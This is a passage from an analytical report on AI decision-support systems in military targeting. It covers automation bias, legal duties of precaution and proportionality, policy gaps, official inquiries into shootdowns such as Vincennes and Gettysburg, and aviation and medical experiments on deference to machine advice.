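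But a cut-off is an explicit number, so a military command can run the list again at 80 and see which 700 people drop out, which it can't do with a colonel's instincts. Whether the software makes a decision easier or harder to challenge therefore depends a good deal on whether the command records these choices and lets reviewers see them.

Avi Goldfarb and Jon Lindsay would say that human judgement was still needed in the valley case, but at different points. In Brookings' *Artificial intelligence in war*, they argue that military problems are usually ambiguous and reliable data scarce, so people will still have to choose what data to gather, what the software should predict and how to act on its predictions. They add that even junior staff will need to understand politics and local conditions. On this view, leaving out the register of vets was bad human judgement, and an army that relies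 on software needs more people who would think to include such data.

Critics can accept nearly all of this. In *Ensuring the exercise of human agency in AI-based military systems*, Bode, Nadibaidze and colleagues also look for human agency across the whole life of a system. The remaining disagreement is about whether armies will provide more human judgement if it becomes more valuable. They may not, and an engineer who sets a cut-off of 70 may not realise that this is a judgement about whom to kill.

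### Defaults, pace and the cost of refusing

The 900 names now appear on a screen, each with the label "member" and a proposed strike. Without the list, an analyst would have asked whether there was enough evidence to attack anyone in particular. The list makes it natural to ask instead whether anything is wrong with an entry. When the evidence is thin, an analyst who asks this will approve a strike they would otherwise have rejected, because nothing in the file contradicts the label.

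Nadibaidze and colleagues say that a person who sees only one option, or a few, finds it hard to choose anything else, and that even the colours on a screen may affect the choice. Woodcock and Dorsey call the way a system arranges options and information around a decision "choice architecture". They say that people stay in the process but increasingly approve outputs instead of questioning the intelligence behind them.

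The cut-off also determines how long analysts can spend on each name. Three analysts working for ten hours have 1,800 minutes between them, which allows nine minutes for each of 200 names or two minutes for each of 900. Nobody ordered them to hurry, and the enemy did nothing to rush them. *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* calls this induced scarcity of time, as opposed to the inherent scarcity a crew faces when a missile is approaching. Woodcock and Dorsey object to treating every delay as inefficiency, because people use slow moments to check and to doubt. Branka Marijan, in *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, similarly fears that judgement will become a matter of procedure.

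Refusing a nomination may also require more justification than approving one. In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, a philosophy paper from Delft University of Technology, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) consider organisations that demand a lengthy justification from anyone who departs from a recommendation. Reviewers keep the formal power to decide, but the software's output becomes the standard they must defend their own views against. Over time they challenge it less, even when they have good reasons to.

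The paper gives two civilian examples of how people can go along with software without trusting it. In a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many had a low opinion of risk-assessment tools such as COMPAS, which estimates whether an offender will reoffend, but preferred to use them because doing so reduced their own professional risk. Doctors who want to prescribe something the NarxCare system advises against may be flagged as "overprescribers", and some could lose their licences.

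In the valley, an analyst might be able to approve a target with one click but have to fill in a form to refuse one. The record would name her if she refused a man who later fired a rocket, but if she approved the vet by mistake, it would show that he scored 74 against a cut-off of 70. She would therefore rather approve a man wrongly than refuse one wrongly. However, the evidence from judges and doctors applies only indirectly to targeting staff, whose forms and incentives are mostly secret.

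In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Michael Horowitz and Laura Resnick Samotin write that people often blame the software for over-reliance that more accurately reflects human error, except where an army's own procedures tell operators to follow recommendations uncritically. They regard automation bias as primarily a matter of human factors and training. Kahn's 2025 essay adds that armed forces have unusual control over their users, through testing, doctrine and rigorous training. An army could, for instance, require a written reason for each approval but not for refusals.

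This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the harm is inevitable. But it implies that procedures affect what reviewers do, which is much of what the critics argue. Kahn also agrees with the critics that a "human in the loop" gives a false sense of security, though part of her reason is that human control can make things worse. For example, the US Navy tells F/A-18 pilots to keep their hands off the stick during a catapult launch because manual corrections make a crash more likely. Training also has limits. In the valley case, even the best-trained analyst would probably still approve the vet as a target if given two minutes and a file that didn't mention his job.

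### How this differs from automation bias

Critics often conflate the structural argument with the claim that people trust machines too much, but the Delft paper makes it possible to separate them. Jovchevski and colleagues define weak automation bias as following the software without consulting accessible evidence that contradicts it, and strong automation bias as following the software even after attending to that evidence. Both kinds require contrary evidence that someone with the right training could realistically have recognised, so evidence in a database does not count if the workload or the design makes it inaccessible.

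Suppose the drone footage shows a sign outside the vet's clinic. An analyst who has time to open the footage but doesn't shows weak automation bias. One who opens it, concludes that the man is a vet, and approves the strike because the scores are usually right shows strong automation bias. If there is no sign, or no time to open the footage, the analyst may approve the same strike without showing either kind. The paper applies this distinction to reports that Israeli analysts spent only seconds on names from a system called Lavender. It argues that if the analysts had no time to verify the names, automation bias did not cause the resulting deaths, and the conduct is better described as wrongful use or malicious misuse of the system.

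A typical experiment on automation bias gives everyone the same evidence and the same time, then measures how far they follow the machine. The structural argument is about the evidence and time people are given, which these experiments hold constant. Finding strong automation bias would therefore not prove that argument, and finding none, as Shereshevsky and two colleagues did, does not refute it.

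Researchers could test the structural argument directly by giving similar reviewers the same cases while changing the cut-off, the number of cases per hour or the form for refusals. If reviewers approved wrong targets about as often after these changes, that would be evidence against the argument. So far, critics rely mainly on reasoning and on reports from wars. Their argument is plausible, but nobody knows how large the effect is.

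Bode's term for the danger, "nominal" control, covers both claims. Bode (2026) told a UN meeting in Geneva that control is nominal when people appear to perform important functions but lack the time, information or cognitive capacity to do so. An army can give its staff time and information regardless of what they think of machines.

### What the law asks of an approval

Three duties in the law of war are at stake. Distinction means directing attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. Precaution, under Article 57 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is not civilian. The United States has not ratified that protocol, but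 its law of war manual also requires feasible precautions.

These rules require a commander to make a reasonable judgement, not necessarily a correct one, based on the information available after feasible checks. States generally take "feasible" to mean what is practically possible in the circumstances. The structural argument has legal consequences here because a command that sets up its work to allow only two minutes of checking might claim that the law required no more. Woodcock and Dorsey worry that fast, high-volume targeting could gradually change what counts as "reasonable" or "feasible", so that the law comes to excuse harm caused by that speed.

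Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) rejects that excuse, arguing that a party which deliberately shortens the time for verification cannot use the lack of time to justify failing to take precautions. That seems right in the valley, where the command could look at the remaining names tomorrow. The argument applies less well when a launcher is about to fire, because the enemy has set the deadline and a short check may be all that anyone can do.

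The law also requires "constant care" to spare civilians throughout military operations. Relying on this duty in Opinio Juris' *Symposium on Military AI and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2024), Bo and Dorsey doubted that software could help an army comply if the objective was to generate as many targets as possible and staff could not examine them in depth. Read this way, the duty also covers choices made before a strike, such as the cut-off and the number of analysts. Responsibility for those choices may be hard to establish. Whether an attack was lawful depends partly on what the commander knew or should have known, and Woodcock and Dorsey point out that complex systems make it harder to trace who had which information.

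Jovchevski and colleagues argue that approving a killing counts as a judgement only if the approver can justify it with reasons about the particular case, such as what the targeted person did and how anyone knows. A system's good track record is a reason to trust it, but they don't think that is enough by itself when lives are at stake. The approver may still follow the recommendation, but must think critically about it and recognise that it could be wrong. Jovchevski and colleagues base this requirement on respect for human dignity, which is also a common argument against fully autonomous weapons. They suggest that an error is morally more troubling when a person deferred to the machine against the evidence than when a fully autonomous system made it, because the person was there to prevent it.

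One could object that a system's record is excellent evidence. Doctors act on blood tests they can't repeat, and the paper accepts that deference can be rational when a system clearly outperforms people at a task they can't check. If the software identifies fighters better than analysts can, requiring analysts to have their own reasons might get more civilians killed. This objection has some force for the principle of distinction, if someone has measured the software's error rate on similar targets in similar conditions.

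It has much less force for proportionality. Software can predict how many people are in a house, but whether their deaths would be excessive is a judgement, for which no error rate exists. In *The erosion of humane judgement in targeting* (2026), Dorsey argues that relying too heavily on computational models could displace the judgement that proportionality needs and make civilian harm seem normal. The problem is older than AI. For some years the US military used "non-combatant casualty cut-off values", numbers of expected civilian deaths above which a commander had to seek higher approval. They were meant to send difficult decisions to higher command, but a commander could easily read such a number as an allowance.

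Practical measures can make approvals more meaningful. Bode recommends that operators cross-check outputs against other sources, be able to contest those outputs, and document their concerns for others in the chain of command. The Delft paper proposes "defeaters", built-in signals that warn of a possible error and require the operator to check the output against other evidence. It also proposes "reflection machines", which prompt people to think critically about a recommendation. Both take time, and the paper recommends such measures only for tasks without severe time pressure.

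### Lawful strikes in greater numbers

Everything so far concerns bad approvals, but Shereshevsky and Shany's argument about restraint applies even when every approval is sound, because software removes a practical limit on how many lawful targets an army can strike.

The law does little to prevent the extra destruction because the proportionality rule applies to each attack separately. Suppose that each strike on a list is expected to kill one civilian, and that this is not excessive given the military advantage. An army that finds and strikes 100 such targets in a year would expect to kill 100 civilians. At fifty targets a day, it would expect to kill 18,250 in a year without any commander breaking the rule.

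One partial check on this is that later targets on a long list are likely to be less important, and a civilian death is harder to justify for a minor target. But commanders have broad discretion in weighing civilian deaths against a target's importance. A supporter of the software could also reply that destroying an enemy's forces quickly may shorten the war and save lives overall, though this is as theoretical as the argument they are replying to.

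As one remedy, Shereshevsky and Shany consider a stricter proportionality rule for strikes that use decision-support systems. The law could presume a strike illegal if the expected civilian harm passed a fixed threshold, or it could allow such strikes only against high-value targets. Shereshevsky admits that "high-value" would be hard to define, and that the rule might encourage defenders to hide among civilians. The threshold would also be a fixed number, which Dorsey distrusts, although it would serve as a ceiling rather than an allowance. Enforcement looks difficult too, because often only the attacker would know whether it had used such software.

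### What the rules say

The main Pentagon policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In *AI Decision Support Systems*, Brianna Rosen and Bill Anderson-Samways say the directive covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons but not software that analyses intelligence, recommends targets or ranks courses of action. They argue that officials have overlooked such software by assuming it preserves human judgement. Kahn reads the American commitment to human judgement more broadly, as applying to any system that might use AI. Both readings may be right, since the principle can apply widely even if the directive's specific requirements do not. The law of war applies whatever tools an army uses, so it still governs the use of software that the directive leaves out.

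Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to extend the directive. The Pentagon would then have to name one person as accountable for each engagement that relies on AI to generate targets, keep auditable records, and conduct a legal review of the software as a "means or method of warfare". They also want people to review every AI-generated target carefully at each stage. If the structural critics are right, this human review would achieve little unless the Pentagon also limited the number of targets or added reviewers.

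The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and nearly 60 countries had endorsed it by October 2024. Under provision G, states should train the people who use or approve military AI to understand its limits and "to mitigate the risk of automation bias". This wording is broad enough to include an analyst approving a list of targets, but the declaration is not legally binding. The provision also addresses only the psychological problem, since a state could train every analyst this way and still give each of them 300 names a day.

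The UN group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapons, which works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, told states in its May 2025 draft to take measures to "detect, correct or mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias". However, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, describes a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. Software that nominates a target and waits for a person to order the strike does not fit this description. The draft's safeguards for human judgement would thus not apply to such software, even when a person must approve its nominations hundreds of times a day.

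The expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript. The report contains agreed elements for an "instrument", but leaves open whether that would be a treaty. Türkiye said that the references to control and human judgement create no new legal standard, and that the group's work should not lead to a binding agreement, according to another United Nations transcript. By contrast, Stop Killer Robots (2026), a campaign for a treaty, counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text. States had set the convention's next review conference for 16–20 November 2026, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*.

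Decision-support systems have no comparable forum. The Asser Institute complained of this in its 2025 submission, saying that attention to them was scattered across various initiatives. The June 2026 Geneva meeting where Bode spoke covered military AI in general, including decision support, but it was an informal exchange of views.

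## Official inquiries into fatal decisions made under pressure

Armed forces rarely publish how a particular target passed review, but after some disasters investigators have reconstructed the decision almost minute by minute. Three well-documented cases come from air defence, where a crew must decide whether an approaching object is a threat, and a fourth is a drone strike. As far as is publicly known, no machine-learning system recommended the target in any of them. But the air defence crews relied on older software that combined sensor data, so the cases can help show whether people under pressure judge badly and whether they defer to machines.

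### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard (Los Angeles Times, *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*). The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time. The airliner had taken off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that Iranian fighters also used, and was flying towards the ship. Vincennes was one of the first ships to carry Aegis, a combat system that tracks many aircraft at once and shows them on shared displays. In a review included in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air* (1988), Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that the ship's captain, Will Rogers, had less than five minutes to decide after he learned of the aircraft.

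The crew first listed the aircraft as "unidentified assumed hostile". A sailor then announced that it was an F-14 fighter, because his Identification Friend or Foe (IFF) equipment, which queries aircraft transponders by radio, had picked up a military code. The airliner was not sending that code. The sailor had aimed the query at the area around the airfield, and the equipment did not automatically follow the airliner as it flew away, so he may have picked up another aircraft's code. One officer suggested the contact might be a commercial flight, but nobody else in the control room questioned the F-14 label.

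The mistake about altitude is harder to explain. The airliner was climbing, as the ship's recorded data correctly showed. But when it was between 15 and 12 miles away, a sailor started reporting that it was descending. Rogers gave the order to fire 20 to 30 seconds after the first such report. Three other crew members believed the aircraft was descending, and the investigators could not establish whether they had reached that view independently. If they had only heard their colleague say it, one sailor's mistake would have looked to Rogers like four separate observations.

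A different version has become common in writing about AI. According to *What is Human in Judgment?*, Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and the crew rejected this output. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a study for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), also say that the system identified a civilian aircraft. Crowe, however, wrote that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify types of aircraft, and that the sensors gave no clear sign that this one was not an F-14. His account is closer to the events and more specific, so it is probably more reliable. On that account, the crew disregarded or misread correct altitude data and gave too much weight to a single stray transponder reading, but they never overruled an identification by Aegis. The case is therefore weaker evidence of algorithm aversion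 than people often suppose, and it also involves some over-trust.

Better software might have prevented both errors. Crowe recommended that the ship's large display show whether a contact was ascending or descending, which would probably have exposed the false altitude reports. A query that stayed locked on the airliner would have removed the basis for the F-14 label. But an automatic comparison with airline timetables might have increased the suspicion, because the flight left 27 minutes late.

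Crowe doubted that correcting the errors would have changed the outcome, because even without the F-14 label the aircraft would have remained "assumed hostile", and it was heading for the ship and not answering warnings. His argument is reasonable, but it also suited the Navy. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* pointed out that Crowe's first public account had the aircraft diving and outside its air corridor, whereas the inquiry found it climbing and inside the corridor. With correct information Rogers would have had less reason to fire, but nobody can know whether he would have held back.

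### The Patriot shootdowns

On the night of 22 March 2003, a US Army Patriot missile battery guarding an air base in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet that was returning there from Iraq, killing both crew members. *Anatomy of a Fratricide* (Shukla, 2026) summarises the British and American investigations. The American board concluded that the battery had mistaken the Tornado for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, and had fired in self-defence. It also thought that the Tornado's identification friend or foe (IFF) system was probably not working. The British board of inquiry estimated that the battery's crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire.

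British investigators criticised the criteria Patriot used to recognise anti-radiation missiles. There was no known threat from such missiles in the area, while friendly jets were landing there routinely, so almost any alarm about one would be false. This is the base-rate problem again. The board also thought a deliberate pause might have given the system time to correct its classification, or the crew time to find another way to check. A pause would have been dangerous if the missile had been real, but that was very unlikely.

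In early April another Patriot engagement killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance. It blamed a chain of failures, "some human and some machine", and found that the system's displays, software and operating rules did not suit the mission. Kahn and colleagues add that in some of the Patriot incidents a person confirmed an engagement against a track the system had misidentified, a commission error that they attribute to automation bias.

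Automation bias is an uncertain explanation for the Tornado shootdown because, as Jovchevski and colleagues define it, it requires accessible contrary evidence. The crew had little. They had one minute to decide, the system had mislabelled the aircraft, and its transponder had not replied. They also had no link to anyone else's radar, and the British board found that the battery lacked the communications equipment to see the wider picture of the airspace.

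Of the fatal incidents in these inquiries, the Tornado shootdown is the one that fused data would have had the best chance of preventing. A link to the wider air picture could have given the battery a source whose errors were unrelated to its own, such as another radar that had tracked the aircraft on its return flight. But a fused picture that relied on the Tornado's own transponder would have repeated the fault.

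### How the Army and Navy trained their crews

Patriot and Aegis offer a rough way to test whether over-trust is simply human nature, because the two systems automate very similar tasks. Kahn and colleagues compare the levels of automation that each service can choose:

| What the software does | What is left to the crew |
|---|---|
| Tracks objects | Label each one as friend, unknown or hostile, and decide whether to fire |
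| Also labels them | Decide which are threats and whether to fire |
| Also picks out the threats | Order each engagement |
| Also fires at threats that meet set criteria | Stop an engagement |

Army guidance from 2002 made fully automatic engagement Patriot's default, because a ballistic missile leaves very little time to decide. Patriot crews trained with rote drills, which critics said taught them little about using judgement. The system also had a reputation for success from the 1991 Gulf War. According to research that Kahn and colleagues quote, operators learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system without question. The Navy, by contrast, assigned several qualified sailors to identify each track, which they could do by hand even when the software was running automatically. The Navy also warned in a 1991 training manual that IFF equipment might well be malfunctioning.

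If crews in the two services developed different habits with similar machines, over-trust must depend partly on training and procedure, which supports Kahn's view that armies can do something about it. But the comparison is loose, because the services faced different threats, and Kahn and colleagues compare doctrine and a handful of accidents, not how often each service's crews accepted wrong labels. The Navy manual also appeared three years after the Vincennes incident, so it doesn't show how that crew had trained. Its scepticism also had a limit: if time was short and the correct IFF reply did not come, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy".

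In November 2024, Kahn and colleagues published their comparison of the Army and Navy, which described the Navy's approach as a bias towards the human. A month later, a Navy crew made the kind of mistake that Kahn and colleagues had associated with the Army.

### USS Gettysburg

Early on 22 December 2024, the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at American F/A-18s that were returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The two men in the leading jet ejected just before it was hit, the other missile missed a second jet by about 100 feet, and nobody died. The ships had been fending off drones and missiles for several hours from the Houthis, the armed group that controls much of Yemen. The Navy released a redacted investigation a year later. *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (U.S. Fleet Forces Command, 2025), which summarises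 it, attributes the incident to a lack of joint training, poor cohesion across the group and a "lack of forceful backup" on the cruiser, meaning the crew did not challenge the captain strongly enough.

By Shukla's reconstruction, the cruiser detected the two jets at 11.23 pm Greenwich time, fired about a minute later, and fired again about 40 seconds after that. The leading jet was flying at only 300 knots and had already checked in with the carrier to land. But the jets appeared as "unknown" on the cruiser's screens, and its crew took them for anti-ship missiles. Observers on the ship believed all friendly aircraft had already landed, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025).

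The crew were also wrong about their own equipment. In the week before the shootdown, the ship's IFF failed about eleven times a day on average. In the last five hours it failed and needed resetting five more times, and nobody reported this to the strike group. The watch then changed, and the new operators did not know about the fault (The Washington Times, 2025). The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025) states that no mechanical failures contributed, but it also lists malfunctions in the IFF and in the radar of a surveillance plane overhead. The investigators clearly thought the equipment mattered, because they wrote of "expectation and false belief" that the IFF and the data link to the aircraft were working.

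To see why that belief was so dangerous, suppose enemy missiles never answer an IFF query and friendly jets fail to answer 1 per cent of the time. A missile is then 100 times as likely as a friendly jet to stay silent. If a fault loses half of all friendly replies, a missile is only about twice as likely to stay silent. A crew unaware of the fault will treat very weak evidence as almost conclusive.

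Investigators faulted the crew for relying too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025). Automation bias is a fairer description here than in the Tornado case, because the crew should have recognised from "multiple data points" that the jets were friendly. But some of the failures had nothing to do with trust in machines. The cruiser was not involved in planning that night's air strikes, and its crew did not understand when the aircraft would return. After the first report of an engagement, with a voice on the radio saying "Stop shooting at us", the strike group's battle watch captain did not order a ceasefire for almost five minutes.

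The ship apparently had an automatic check meant to prevent such an accident. Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, described it in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown* before the Navy released its findings. He wrote that the system queries a target's IFF before any launch and will not fire if the reply is friendly. His unnamed sources told him that software faults had held up friendly IFF messages inside the ship's computers. They also said that one operator had recognised the jet from its radar emissions and pressed a button to report it, but that this report was held up in the same way.

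This account is unofficial, though Navy officers later confirmed part of it. They told reporters that the IFF software problem affected ships "across the board", and that the service had spent over $55 million correcting faults in Aegis, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. An IFF check blocks a shot only when it receives a friendly reply, so when it breaks down it lets the shot go ahead. A prominent warning that the IFF was failing might have helped more than another source of identification. Eyer also believed the ship's system for sharing radar data with other units would have recognised the jet if it had been working. Fused data would probably have prevented the shootdown, but the cruiser's equipment for providing it was faulty.

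### The Kabul drone strike

On 29 August 2021, during the American withdrawal from Afghanistan, a US drone fired a missile at a white Toyota Corolla in a Kabul courtyard, killing ten civilians, seven of them children. Three days earlier, a suicide bomber at the city's airport had killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans, and US forces had received intelligence warnings of another attack involving a car of this type. The people watching the drone's video followed the car for about eight hours and interpreted the driver's stops and the containers he loaded as preparations for an attack. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation.

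Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force inspector general, led the inquiry. He attributed the strike to errors in carrying it out, poor communication, and confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes. He found no violation of the law of war. The video showed a child at the scene about two minutes before the launch, but Said judged that a viewer would have noticed the child only if they were looking for one.

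No AI recommendation is known to have played any part. The team treated its own suspicion much as Christo's analyst treated the software's score in the Airwars story, so reviewers can become attached to a wrong answer without a machine. A tool that searched the video for children might have caught what people missed, but it would have had to work on a brief, unclear image, and the team would have had to act on its alert within two minutes. It is less clear that data fusion would have helped. A database that linked the car to the aid organisation could have cast doubt on the whole theory. But software that had only the warning about a white Corolla and a list of the driver's stops might have produced a high threat score, which would have made the team more confident.

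### Whether judgement fails under fire

The three air defence cases fit the premise that human judgement gets worse under fire. Each crew believed that a weapon or a hostile aircraft was coming at them and had between one and five minutes to decide, and the Vincennes was also in a gun battle. David Carlson, who commanded the nearby frigate USS Sides, later wrote that he had seen the same aircraft climbing and judged it to be no threat. The Sides was not fighting the gunboats, but it also had a different crew and position, so this rough comparison cannot isolate the effect of stress, and experiments are better suited to doing so.

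Such a mistake can happen without danger or a lack of time. In Kabul, the people who watched the car were not under fire and had most of a day. They did feel pressure, because they thought another bombing was imminent. But a steadier or better-rested team might have made the same mistake if it had started from the same belief, and software that is unaffected by stress would not have fixed that.

Pressure can lead people to disregard correct data from machines as well as to trust false data. The Patriot crews accepted a false label, while the Vincennes crew misreported an altitude that their equipment showed correctly. On the Gettysburg, people relied on the lack of a signal from a broken IFF and overlooked other data that would have corrected the mistake. Simply training crews to be more sceptical of their equipment could make mistakes like the Tornado shootdown rarer but mistakes like the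 false altitude reports more common.

This also weakens the argument that software will help because people judge badly under stress. A frightened crew that can misread an altitude can also misread an AI system's advice. After the shootdown, Crowe and the defense secretary, Frank Carlucci, visited a mock-up of the Aegis control room. Crowe concluded that captains needed a way to separate crucial information from the rest without looking back and forth between displays. More data would not have helped Rogers much unless he could take it in within seconds.

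### What inquiries cannot show

Investigators study these cases because they went wrong, so their reports cannot be used to calculate an error rate. That would also require knowing how often crews saw a friendly aircraft that looked suspicious and correctly held their fire, and nobody opens an inquiry into those occasions. Houthi forces had tried to attack Navy ships more than 200 times before the Gettysburg shootdown, and over 30 American warships took part in the fighting, but these figures don't show that such errors are rare because they don't count those encounters. CBS News' *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz* (2026) reported that another American aircraft had wrongly targeted an F-16 on 4 December, which is a further known failure but does not help establish the rate.

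Casualty figures do not measure how often people misidentify targets either. Gadsden and Outteridge (2006) counted deaths during the main fighting in Iraq between 21 March and 30 April 2003. Friendly fire caused 6 of the 33 British deaths and 19 of the 139 American ones. Those shares are high enough to show that misidentification is a serious problem, but they also depend on how many troops died from other causes, and they exclude civilians.

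Investigators know the outcome, which makes warnings stand out. The child in the Kabul video is easier to notice for someone who knows that children died there, and a low, slow contact clearly looks like a landing jet to someone who knows that it was one. Hindsight also affects claims about technology. It is easy to design a check that would have caught a known error, but much harder to say how many false warnings that check would have raised on all the other nights.

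Verdicts on whether a decision was reasonable are even less reliable evidence of human judgement. Crowe found no culpable conduct on the Vincennes after 290 people had died, and wrote that Rogers had no other prudent course given what he believed. The Navy called the Gettysburg captain's decision "neither reasonable nor prudent", although everyone survived. The facts differed, and the Gettysburg's captain had commanded a ship with known faults, but the inquiries also applied different standards. Crowe considered what Rogers believed at the time, while the later investigators judged the decision against the "totality of information" available. The armed forces that had made the mistakes also ran both inquiries.

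A lesson from one disaster can also contribute to the next. After an Iraqi jet hit the frigate USS Stark with missiles in 1987, the Navy revised its rules of engagement to make clear that captains did not have to wait to be shot at before defending their ships. Rogers was operating under those rules a year later when he had to decide whether to fire on Flight 655.

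## Experiments in aviation and medicine

Experiments can show how often people follow wrong advice, which accident inquiries cannot. Researchers choose in advance when the machine will be wrong, and they can compare people who have its help with people who don't. Most of these experiments have used civilians, at first in flight simulators and later in medicine.

### The flight simulator experiments

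In an influential early study, *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) ran a simulated flight task with and without a computer aid. According to *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on the research, eighty students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching gauges and a map. They had to press a button when a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. Half also had the computer aid, which announced these events and displayed instructions. Over 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for another six. The experimenters told the students that the aid could be wrong but the gauges and map were always right.

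Aviation Today (2000) reported that students with the aid missed 41 per cent of the events it failed to announce, compared with 3 per cent for students without it. Students with the aid also followed about 65 per cent of its wrong instructions, although the instruments on the same screen contradicted those instructions.

The students with the aid still did better overall, with about 89 correct responses out of 100 compared with 84 for those without it. They gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events where the aid was right, and about 6 fewer on the 12 where it was wrong. If they had treated a less accurate aid the same way, the benefit would have disappeared once the aid was wrong about one time in five.

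The students deferred to the aid even though they underestimated its reliability. They guessed that it announced only about 81 per cent of events, when it announced 94 per cent, so blind faith doesn't explain their mistakes very well. Those who followed more of its wrong instructions also tended to agree that the aid let them offload responsibility for the task.

Professional pilots made similar mistakes. In simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco, the cockpit display showed a false message that an engine was on fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots that five other indicators could confirm a fire, but nearly all the pilots shut down the engine. On a questionnaire afterwards, they said the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

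### The early reviews

Two reviews from the 2010s are still widely cited, though both are dated and neither covers large language models. Goddard (2012), in *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support*, pooled healthcare trials and found that people were 26 per cent more likely, in relative terms, to decide wrongly with wrong advice than with none. In the underlying trials, people decided wrongly in about 54 per cent of cases with wrong advice and 42 per cent with no advice. In four studies that also recorded people's answers before they saw the advice, people switched from a correct answer to a wrong one in 6 to 11 per cent of cases. Goddard noted that hardly any of the studies reported how reliable the software was, which makes it impossible to say whether people trusted it too much.

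Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, reviewed 40 studies from aviation, healthcare and other fields. They found automation bias even when people were doing a single task, although researchers had generally believed it appeared only when people were doing several at once. These single tasks typically required a person to diagnose something, and the machine's answer was difficult to check. Reviewing a target file is closer to diagnosis than to watching gauges.

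The most quoted finding from these experiments is that people trust reliable aids more uncritically. *What is Human in Judgment?* reports that people made more automation-bias errors with an aid that was consistently very accurate than with one whose accuracy fluctuated, so steadiness may matter as well as accuracy. Trusting a better machine more is also partly sensible. If reviewers accept 80 per cent of the errors of a system that is wrong once in 100 cases, fewer than one error per 100 cases gets through, compared with four if they accept 40 per cent of the errors of a system that is wrong ten times in 100. The better system is still safer, but its reviewers are less likely to catch its errors if it suddenly gets worse, for instance because an enemy has learned to fool it.

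*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) shows how much the effect of software advice depends on whether the advice is right. The researchers gave 120 medical students in Australia lists of medicines to prescribe, each containing one dangerous mistake. The software either displayed a correct alert, gave no help, or missed the mistake and warned against a safe medicine instead.

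| Software | Students missed the dangerous mistake | Students withheld the safe medicine |
|---|---|---|
| No alerts | 49% | 7% |
| Correct alerts | 8% | 5% |
| Wrong alerts | 78% | 64% |

The experimenters had told the students that the alerts were occasionally wrong and that they should always check them against an on-screen drug reference.

### Recent trials with doctors

Students might defer to AI because they know little, so Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, tested 28 pathology experts, more than half of whom had over 15 years of experience. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images, then did so again at least two weeks later with an AI model's estimate on the screen. The model was real, and its detections were very accurate on about half the images and substantially wrong on the rest.

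The AI reduced the experts' average error in estimating the percentage of tumour cells in a sample. But some genetic tests need at least 25 per cent, and the AI did not help much in judging whether samples met that threshold. In 67 of the 560 assisted assessments, an expert moved their estimate across the threshold to agree with the AI. Of those changes, 29 corrected a mistake and 38 created one. An aid can therefore improve estimates on average while making the yes-or-no decision slightly worse, which is a risk for any system that turns a score into a category.

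Rosbach and colleagues count the 38 new mistakes, about 7 per cent of the 560 assessments, as automation bias. In many of those assessments the AI was right or the expert was already wrong, so nobody could have been misled, and the figure does not mean that experts resisted 93 per cent of wrong advice. However, some experts might have changed their answers after two weeks even without the AI, and the experiment had no second unaided round to measure how often.

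Other researchers have deliberately inserted errors into AI recommendations. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports on a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training in how language models work and how to evaluate their output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. About 70 per cent did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 73 per cent on diagnostic reasoning, while the others scored 85 per cent.

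After adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. Only half the cases contained errors, so the gap on those cases was probably nearer 28 points. The trial had no group working without AI, so it shows how much worse doctors did with bad advice than with good advice, but not whether they would have done better with no advice.

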